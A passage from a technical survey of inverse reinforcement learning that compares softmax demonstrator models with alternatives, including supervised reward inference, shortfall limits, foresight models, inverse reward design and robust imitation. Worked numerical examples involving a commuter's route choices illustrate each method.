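Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect on simulated grids with a Bayesian method. They chose four values of β, from nearly random to optimal behaviour, and interpreted each kind of demonstrator using all four. They repeated this with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. They measured the difference between the probability the demonstrator gave to the best action and the probability the learner predicted for it.

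With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a lower β than the true one, because the low value kept it from inferring too much from a handful of actions. Using the true value mattered more as the number of demonstrations grew. Across the tests, slightly underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it.

Bajgar and colleagues evaluated predicted actions rather than the error in the reward, and their demonstrators followed the softmax rule. Their result is useful for choosing β when data are scarce, but it doesn't show that a low β protects against systematic mistakes. Villin and colleagues analyse the effect of a wrong temperature theoretically. Their guarantee for rewards learned across several environments still holds, with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the behaviour that the model treats as optimal.

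### Learning from people whose goals are known

A learner might avoid assuming a particular bias by learning how people err. Rohin Shah, Noah Gundotra, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan tried this in 2019. In one version of their method, they train a neural network on demonstrators whose reward functions are known, so that it predicts each demonstrator's policy from her reward. For a new demonstrator, the learner searches for the reward that would make the network produce her policy. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

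*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the model of the person. It trains a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour labelled with their rewards. Suppose a robot arm always reaches for the mirror image of its goal. A softmax learner would take the mirror image for the goal, but a learner trained on labelled examples can learn to infer the real goal. The labels remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described, because they show which rewards go with which behaviour.

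Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data and a flexible enough network, the inferred reward approaches the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probability given the behaviour. Acting on that average gives the highest expected reward possible from the same evidence. The guarantee holds only if new demonstrators behave like those in the training set.

They tested the method on simulated robot tasks with randomly placed goals. In the full version, the learner trained on 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their true reward. The score is 1 if the hand or object ends up at the goal and 0 if it ends up no closer than it started. In one test, the arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with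 0.90 for one trained on the true reward. Three standard imitation methods scored zero or less, which is unsurprising because they had only these demonstrations to learn from and no labelled rewards.

In a harder test, the demonstrating arm circled the wrong position. The table shows how the score depended on the amount of training data. With the true reward, the robot scored 0.96 at reaching and 0.90 at picking and placing.

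| Training tasks | Reaching, 100 labels per task | Reaching, 10,000 labels per task | Picking and placing, 100 labels per task | Picking and placing, 10,000 labels per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 320 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 1,280 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

The data sets range from 8,000 labels, which people could supply by hand, to 12.8 million, which is practical only with a simulator. When the labelled states did not cover everywhere the robot might go, the robot sometimes found and exploited places where the inferred reward was wrongly high.

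Schwarzer and colleagues also ran their method on the simulated grids from the 2019 study, with 5,000 pairs of policies and rewards. It recovered nearly all the available reward for six kinds of biased demonstrator, with and without softmax noise. It matched or beat the 2019 method in every case.

None of these tests involved people. Researchers could collect similar data from people by assigning them goals and recording what they do, but they would then have to assume that people make the same mistakes when they pursue their own goals. To label the behaviour of the smoker who wishes to quit, they would first have to determine what she really wants.

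### Limits on each demonstrator's shortfall

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) describe a learner that needs only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy, not a model of how she chooses. The learner keeps every reward function under which every demonstrator stays within her limit.

Suppose the rewards for the three routes are non-negative and add up to 1, a convention that Kim and colleagues use to fix the scale. One driver always takes the motorway and another always takes the mixed route. The researcher knows that neither driver's route falls more than 0.2 short of the best. Rewards of 0.27 for each of these routes and 0.46 for the town road are consistent with this, so the best route may be one that neither driver took. A softmax learner given the same data would lower the town road's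 reward without limit.

Equal rewards for all three routes also fit, so the learner still needs a way to choose a reward. Kim and colleagues pick the one that favours the demonstrators most strongly over a baseline, such as choosing at random. In the example, this gives the town road a reward of zero and splits the total between the other two. The learner again ranks the untried road worst, this time because it assumes the drivers do better than chance.

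Adding a demonstrator never widens the set of possible rewards, and it is sure to narrow the set if her declared limit is small enough for the amount of new ground she covers. If she spends 30% of her time on actions that nobody has shown before, and the earlier data cover 100 combinations of state and action, a limit below 0.003 is enough. The set can also shrink toward the right rewards when no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that every seriously wrong reward conflicts with at least one demonstrator's limit.

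Kim and colleagues compare their method with a maximum-entropy method that presets β for each demonstrator according to her declared limit. They prove that the maximum-entropy method can remain wrong by a fixed amount on data for which their own method's error is arbitrarily small. The maximum-entropy method fits one reward to all the data together, so frequent actions look valuable even when they are mistakes.

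Their main experiment uses a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. The simulated demonstrators ignore any portals they don't know. In one series, each demonstrator knows one more portal than the last, and the twentieth knows them all. In the other, each knows a different single portal. The learner receives 100 trajectories from each demonstrator. The researchers declare a limit of 0.1 for every demonstrator and set β to 1 for the maximum-entropy method. The table gives the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps, where zero is perfect.

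| Demonstrators | Increasing knowledge, limits | Increasing knowledge, maximum entropy | One portal each, limits | One portal each, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knew a different portal, the maximum-entropy learner learned hardly more from twenty demonstrators than from one. Suppose twenty drivers each know a different shortcut. At the entrance to each shortcut, one driver turns off and 19 drive past. A softmax learner with β = 1 infers that the shortcut is worth log 19, or about 2.9, less than the ordinary road. More drivers with the same gaps in their knowledge would only reinforce that inference.

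The researchers ran a similar test with a small language model and five arithmetic tools. Each of the five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. After training, the method based on limits ranked a fully correct answer above one with at most one error 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy. A reward that treated all answers alike would have scored 50%.

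These results are strong evidence against pooling demonstrators with different blind spots under one softmax model. The researchers used a single value of β on the grid, and another might have done better, but no positive β would make the shortcut look better than the road that 19 drivers in 20 prefer. The alternative method depends on the declared limits. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, and a researcher who doesn't know the reward will find it hard to say how far a demonstrator falls short of the best. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data.

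### Persistent habits and limited foresight

Two other approaches keep the softmax formula but change what it applies to. In 2022, Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan proposed a softmax distribution over whole policies, so that a person's deviations can persist from one decision to the next. Suppose, for simplicity, that the smoker from the earlier example either smokes every evening or never does. If the habit counts as one choice and never smoking is worth 1 more, the model assigns a 27% probability to her smoking every evening.

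A learner that sees her smoke on ten evenings then assigns a 73% probability to her preferring to smoke. If it treated the evenings as independent choices, it would give odds of about 22,000 to 1. The approach makes the learner less overconfident without any labelled examples, but it still favours the wrong conclusion about someone who wants to quit.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) vary how far ahead the modelled person plans. Their method learns one reward and several policies, each of which adds up that reward over a different number of steps. Another network sets how much weight each policy gets in each situation. The method needs no labelled rewards, but the researchers have to choose the possible planning depths in advance, and each training round takes about four times as much computing time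 as with the standard method.

The data came from two simulated road games played in real time. In one, 52 participants crossed a road on foot, and in the other, 47 overtook cars on a motorway. The standard method is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people plan over the full length of the task and choose by the softmax rule. The table shows how well each method predicted participants' actions in episodes held out from training. Accuracy is the share of participants' actions that the method ranked first.

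| Method | Crossing, accuracy | Crossing, log loss | Motorway, accuracy | Motorway, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 54.9% | 15.67 | 62.9% | 4.42 |
| One planning depth | 61.0% | 2.11 | 65.4% | 2.68 |
| Depth fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 1.66 | 67.5% | 1.74 |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 1.58 | 71.8% | 1.51 |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 0.95 | 79.4% | 0.62 |

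Letting the depth vary gave the best predictions among the methods that learn a reward. Limiting everyone to one depth accounts for 6 of the 10 points gained in the crossing game, but less than 3 of the 9 gained in the motorway game. Behaviour cloning, which learns no reward, predicted better than all of these methods.

The log losses look worse for the reward-learning methods. Players had five actions, so a forecast that gave each a probability of one fifth would have a log loss of 1.61 (with natural logarithms). The standard method did far worse than this in both games because it often gave a high probability to the wrong action. Even the method with varying depth was only slightly better than the uniform forecast.

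A poor model of planning made the predictions bad but hardly affected the inferred rewards. The rewards from the standard method and the new one had an average correlation of 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the motorway game. The correlations between two runs of the new method were only slightly higher, at about 0.80 and 0.87. This is encouraging for users of the standard method, although two methods that share most of their assumptions could agree on a reward that is wrong.

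There is little independent evidence that the inferred depth measures real foresight. Participants with higher anxiety scores showed less variation in depth in the crossing game, with a correlation of −0.30. After Kim and colleagues controlled for how well people played, the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant.

### When the softmax model is good enough

The evidence favours the softmax model when the learner has only a few numbers to infer and the demonstrators know the task well and, despite some mistakes, choose the best action more often than any other. Taxi drivers on familiar roads probably come close to meeting these conditions. With only a few demonstrations, a fairly low β is safer.

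The model is a poor choice for novices who improve while the learner is watching, and for groups whose members know different things. More data won't fix either problem. Fitting each person separately would at least stop the demonstrations of people who know less from outweighing those of people who know more, but it requires enough demonstrations from each person. People who repeatedly act against their own wishes are harder still to model, because each alternative needs some information about those wishes that their behaviour doesn't provide.

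A model's predictive accuracy is an unreliable guide to whether its reward is right. In the road games, models that predicted worse than a uniform guess had much the same reward as models that predicted better. A flexible enough reward can also fit almost any behaviour. Behaviour cloning may work better for someone who only wants to predict actions in familiar conditions.

A more direct check is to give people a goal and see whether the learner recovers it, as Hong and colleagues did with the landing pad. A developer could pay the commuter to get to work as quickly as possible for a few weeks. The correct reward for a motorway mile, apart from the time it takes, would then be zero. If the learner still infers that she dislikes motorways, it has probably mistaken her false belief about traffic jams for a preference, and its conclusions about her ordinary trips are likely to contain the same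 error.

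## How a robot should act on the uncertainty

A robot that has learned from the commuter's trips may still not know which route she will take tomorrow, what she wants from a journey, or whether the softmax rule describes her. The entropy in a maximum-entropy fit measures only the uncertainty about her route. Suppose one observer has recorded ten of her trips and another a thousand, and that both sets average 8 motorway miles per trip. Both observers infer a reward of 0.212 per motorway mile and make the same forecast, which has an entropy of 1.16 bits. But the standard error of the inferred reward is about 0.10 after ten trips and 0.01 after a thousand. If she is avoiding a railway crossing that neither observer recorded, both are wrong about her reasons, and neither the entropy nor the standard error will reveal the mistake.

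The standard fit therefore gives a distribution over behaviour and a single estimate of the reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as looking for a distribution over reward functions, but in its equations the distribution is over paths, and the result is the one set of weights that makes the demonstrations most probable. A robot that needs a distribution over rewards has to use a Bayesian method such as Ramachandran and Amir's.

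### Keeping clear of people who are hard to predict

For some tasks, a robot only has to predict what a person will do. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, considered a small drone crossing a room where someone is walking. The drone assumes that the person is heading for a known place and predicts each step with the softmax rule. The value of a step is minus the distance the person would walk by taking it and then going straight to the goal.

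The drone doesn't fix β in advance. It keeps a probability b(β) for each of about ten values, and updates them whenever she takes a step u from a position x:

new b(β) = P(u | x, β) b(β) / Σ P(u | x, β′) b(β′)

Suppose she can step forwards, backwards, left or right, her goal is far ahead, and the drone considers only β = 0.05 and β = 10, initially with equal probability. She almost always steps forwards if β is 10, but does so 26% of the time if it is 0.05. After three forward steps, the drone gives β = 10 a probability of 98%. If she then steps left, that probability falls to 1%, and the probability the drone gives to her next step being forwards falls from 99% to 27%.

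Fisac and colleagues interpret β as confidence in the model rather than as a measure of the person's rationality. Someone who sidesteps a puddle is behaving sensibly, but a drone that doesn't know about the puddle should trust its predictions less. Between observations, the drone moves its probabilities for the different values of β slightly closer together, so that the person's older steps count for less.

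To plan a flight, the drone calculates the probability that she will be within collision range of each point on the path, allowing for the furthest it could stray from the path. It rejects any point where this probability exceeds 1%. The limit applies to each moment separately, so the risk over a whole flight can be higher. Fisac and colleagues accept this because the drone keeps replanning as she moves.

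The experiments used recordings of 48 walks by 16 people, with a simulated drone flying around the replayed walkers. They compared the adaptive method with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a goal that the drone knew about, all three methods were about equally safe. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than the drones with fixed values, which also came closer to the person. In a third test, people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one. The drone kept similar distances with all three methods, but it was several seconds faster with the adaptive one. The recorded people could not react to the drone, so the tests don't show how people would behave around a real one.

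The drone with a fixed β of 0.05 came too close even though its forecasts were the most spread out. A spread-out forecast gives little probability to any one place, including the place where the person is going. If she is equally likely to step in any of four directions, the chance that she takes four steps to the left in a row is 0.4%. With a 1% limit, the drone would treat the square four steps to her left as safe even if she were walking steadily towards it. By the time she was two steps away, the probability would be 6%, and a drone that replans would have to move.

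### Planning when the reward is uncertain

Inverse reward design is a method for robots that may have the wrong goal. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward function that a designer writes as evidence of what she wants. Suppose she wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and she tests it on a map with only dirt and grass. She forgets about lava, so the reward she writes has no penalty for it. The probability that she writes a particular reward function is assumed to be proportional to

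exp(β × true reward of the behaviour it produces on the test map)

Penalising lava would have made no difference on a map without lava. The robot therefore learns nothing from the evidence about how bad lava is, and its uncertainty about this stays as wide as it was in the prior.

One approximation uses the maximum-entropy path model. The robot works out how it would behave on the test map with the written reward and treats that behaviour as a set of demonstrations. In this calculation, β sets the number of demonstrations. Bayes's rule then gives the posterior, the updated distribution over rewards.

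The robot then needs a rule for choosing actions under uncertainty. It could choose the action with the best average over the posterior, the best worst case, or the best average over a chosen share of the least favourable possibilities. The last measure, called conditional value at risk, comes from finance.

Suppose a self-driving car is considering three possibilities for what the commuter wants. She may care only about the average journey time (70% likely), hate traffic jams (20%) or fear the railway crossing on the mixed route (10%). The table scores each route by the minutes it saves compared with a 32-minute bus ride. A jam subtracts a further 40 if she hates jams, and the crossing subtracts 4 if she fears it. As before, the motorway takes 26 minutes on average and has a 20% chance of a jam.

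| Route | Only time matters | Hates jams | Fears the crossing | Average | Average of worst 30% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 6 | −2 | 6 | **4.4** | 0.67 | −2 |
| Mixed route | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3.6 | **2.67** | 0 |
| Town road | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **2** |

The motorway is best on average, the mixed route has the best tail average, and the town road is best in the worst case. A smaller tail makes the car more cautious. The car takes the motorway if the tail covers more than 60% of the probability, and the town road if the tail covers less than 20%.

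Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the average is the same as planning with the average reward function, so the robot ignores its uncertainty. The car would plan for a driver who loses 8 in a jam and 0.4 at the crossing, who fits none of the three explanations. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) notes the same equivalence and uses the average anyway. In its method, a designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments and the robot combines them.

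The worst-case rule has a different weakness. Its choice depends on what the scores are compared with. If the car measures every route against the motorway instead of the bus, the motorway scores zero under all three explanations. Each alternative scores below zero under at least one of them, so the rule chooses the motorway. If the car measures every route against the mixed route, the rule chooses the mixed route. The average rule chooses the motorway in every case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the best in their tests was the average behaviour on the designer's test map. They expect the right reference point to depend on the situation.

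A robot usually has only a sample of possible rewards, which may not include the worst one. With ten random draws from the three explanations, there is a 35% chance that fear of the crossing never appears. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot did better when it took the worst sampled reward separately at each step instead of one worst reward for the whole path. Choosing at each step is more cautious, and no single sample has to be right about every kind of terrain.

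The tests used simulated grids where 5% of the squares were lava. A robot that planned with the written reward drove into lava in its way, while the cautious robot largely avoided it. The method worked even when the robot had no lava detector and only 50 raw measurements of each square. It worked less well when the designer had based the reward on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and targets. The robot then had to learn from behaviour planned with the classifier's labels. Those labels are not a weighted sum of the raw measurements, which made it harder to find a reward that matched the behaviour and to judge how uncertain that reward was.

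A cautious robot also avoids good surprises. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim of cautious planning as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled possibilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that plans this way would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer more questions would be key to solving this problem.

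### Asking instead of guessing

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the posterior to choose questions. In its example, a person teaches a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee. She carefully keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to her. A softmax learner may then wrongly conclude that she doesn't mind hot coffee near her. Planning for the worst case won't help if every reward the robot considers plausible contains the same mistake.

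Their robot first uses an existing method to work out which features the person demonstrated carefully and which she neglected. A language model identifies features irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the carefully demonstrated features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which she prefers, choosing the pair whose answer should reduce the entropy of its posterior the most. It also tells her which features to focus on when she answers.

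In simulations with a robot arm, the corrected starting point improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, both the corrected starting point and the explanations significantly improved the inferred reward, and each made the other more effective.

The question that reduces entropy the most is not always the most useful for making a decision. Suppose the car can ask the commuter one yes-or-no question, she answers truthfully, and the car then maximises the average score.

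| Question | Reduction in entropy | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Do you care only about time? | 0.88 bits | 0.6 |
| Do you hate traffic jams? | 0.72 bits | 1.2 |
| Do you fear the railway crossing? | 0.47 bits | 0 |

The question about jams is worth twice as much as the one about time, because her answer determines exactly when the car should avoid the motorway. The question about the crossing is worthless here, since the car would take the motorway whatever she answered. Choosing questions by entropy makes more sense if the robot will later use the reward for many different decisions.

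### When the model of the person may be wrong

A robot can also avoid assuming that the person follows the softmax rule or any other particular rule. Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang, in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, set this up in 2021 as a game between a learner, who chooses a policy π, and an imaginary demonstrator, who chooses a policy ρ. The learner looks for the policy that achieves

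min over π of max over ρ of L(π, ρ)

where L measures how much the two policies differ, and ρ can be any policy with the observed feature averages. The learner therefore prepares for the least favourable demonstrator who fits the data. Bashiri and colleagues prove that if the players choose distributions over paths and L is log loss, the solution is the maximum-entropy path model of Ziebart and colleagues. Other losses lead to other generalised entropies, as in Grünwald and Dawid's theory.

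Under some loss functions, the robust learner doesn't randomise. Suppose a car picks a route each morning without knowing which one the commuter would have picked, and loses 1 if they differ. If she averages 8 motorway miles a trip, she must take the motorway on at least 60% of her trips, so a car that always takes it is wrong at most 40% of the time. If she takes the motorway on 60% of trips and the mixed route on 40%, a car that picks routes at random in the maximum-entropy proportions (68% motorway, 24% mixed and 8% the remaining route) is wrong about half the time.

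Always taking the motorway protects only against mismatches. The car drives 10 motorway miles a trip compared with her 8, which would be bad if she disliked motorways. The insurance example had the same problem, because the guarantee covered one loss and the decision depended on another.

An earlier algorithm for such games used mixtures of complete plans, each specifying an action for every state at every step. With ten states, four actions and five steps, there are about 10³⁰ such plans. Bashiri and colleagues track the probability of each combination of state and action at each step, which takes only 200 numbers for each player. This makes the game a convex problem if the loss is a sum over states and actions. They report significant benefits on synthetic data and in a simulation of highway driving.

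The method still relies on the recorded features, the observed averages and the known odds. It also imitates the demonstrator's mistakes. If the commuter avoids the motorway because of a false belief about jams, a robust imitator will avoid it too. Correcting her mistake requires some of the information about goals that learned models of bias need.

### Does acting randomly make a robot robust?

Many engineers train robots by maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for random action to a known reward. They had long suspected that the resulting policies cope well with disturbances. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved this for certain disturbances.

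Their first theorem covers an opponent who changes the reward. The opponent knows the robot's policy, but not which action it will pick, and replaces the rewards r(a) with r′(a). For a single choice, the opponent must keep the sum of exp(r(a) − r′(a)) over all actions below a fixed limit. The lowest expected reward the opponent can force on the robot is then the original expected reward plus the entropy of the policy, minus a constant. Maximising expected reward plus entropy therefore maximises the robot's expected reward in this worst case.

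For example, a robot might choose between two routes worth 1 and 0, with the limit set at 2, the lowest value that lets the opponent leave the rewards unchanged. The softmax policy with β = 1 takes the better route 73% of the time. The opponent's most damaging change against this policy makes both routes worth 0.62, so the robot gets 0.62. If the robot always took the better route, the opponent could reduce its reward to almost 0.31. If it tossed a coin, the opponent could reduce its reward to 0.5.

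The result depends on the opponent's limit being a trade-off, where the more it lowers one reward, the less it can lower the other. If it could lower each reward by up to 0.5 independently, acting randomly would be a disadvantage, because the softmax policy would guarantee only 0.23, while always taking the better route would guarantee 0.5.

The second theorem covers changes in how the world responds to the robot's actions. It gives a lower bound on performance under all sufficiently similar dynamics, but only if the robot is trained on a more pessimistic reward than the one it is meant to earn. This pessimistic reward combines the logarithm of the original reward, which must be positive, with the entropy of the next state. Calculating it generally takes a good model of the environment. Eysenbach and Levine also show that the amount of change the theorem allows is at least as large as the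 entropy of the robot's policy, so more random policies can tolerate larger changes. They caution that the policies may not be robust to the kinds of change that other researchers usually study.

In one of their simulated experiments, a robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the most damaging way to move the hole. With small shifts, the ordinary and maximum-entropy policies both succeeded nearly every time. Only the maximum-entropy policy still worked with shifts of 1.5 or 2 cm, and neither worked with larger ones. In another task, the robot pushed a puck towards a goal, and the researchers moved it partway through. Only the policy trained with the largest entropy bonus coped with the larger disturbances.

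The maximum-entropy policy had learned many ways of doing each task, so some still worked after the change. In a navigation task, it also moved predictably near hazards and more randomly elsewhere. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere to an ordinary policy helped it get around a new obstacle but also sent it into the hazards. The robots in these tests could not retrain after the change. But a car that detects that the motorway is closed can choose another road, which is better than having picked one by luck.

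### What randomness costs

The price of this protection has an upper limit. Maximum-entropy training maximises the discounted return plus 1/β times the discounted entropy. The best ordinary policy needs no randomness, so it can beat the random policy by at most the entropy bonus that the random policy collects. The entropy of a choice among n actions is at most log n, and therefore

return lost ≤ log n / (β(1 − γ))

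With five actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 10. The loss is at most 1.6 for β = 10 and at most 0.16 for β = 100. For β = 1 the formula gives a bound of 16, which is uninformative because the robot can't lose more than 10. Pitis proves that the return never falls as β rises. A high β therefore loses little return, but it also makes the policy less random and reduces the protection that Eysenbach and Levine describe.

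The actual loss is often well below the limit. The robot loses 0.27 in a single choice between two routes worth 1 and 0 with β = 1, compared with a limit of 0.69. The loss is larger when there are many poor actions. In the earlier example of one good action and a hundred poor ones, the softmax policy with β = 1 loses 2.5 out of a possible 3.

Randomness can also protect against uncertainty about what a person wants, but the robot has to choose the probabilities for that purpose. In the example with three explanations, always taking the town road guarantees a score of 2. A car that takes the motorway a third of the time and the mixed route otherwise also guarantees an average of at least 2. It averages 2 if the commuter hates jams or fears the crossing, and 4.67 if she cares only about time. A softmax policy with β = 1, based on the average scores in the table, would average about zero if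 she hates jams.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of possible rewards, some other reward function makes maximum-entropy training produce the most robust policy. That reward is the logarithm of the probability the robust policy gives each route, here −1.10 for the motorway and −0.41 for the mixed route, with the town road ruled out. The designer therefore has to find the robust policy before writing the reward. The guarantee also covers only the average over many trips, so if the commuter does fear the railway crossing, the car will still take her over it on two mornings out of three.
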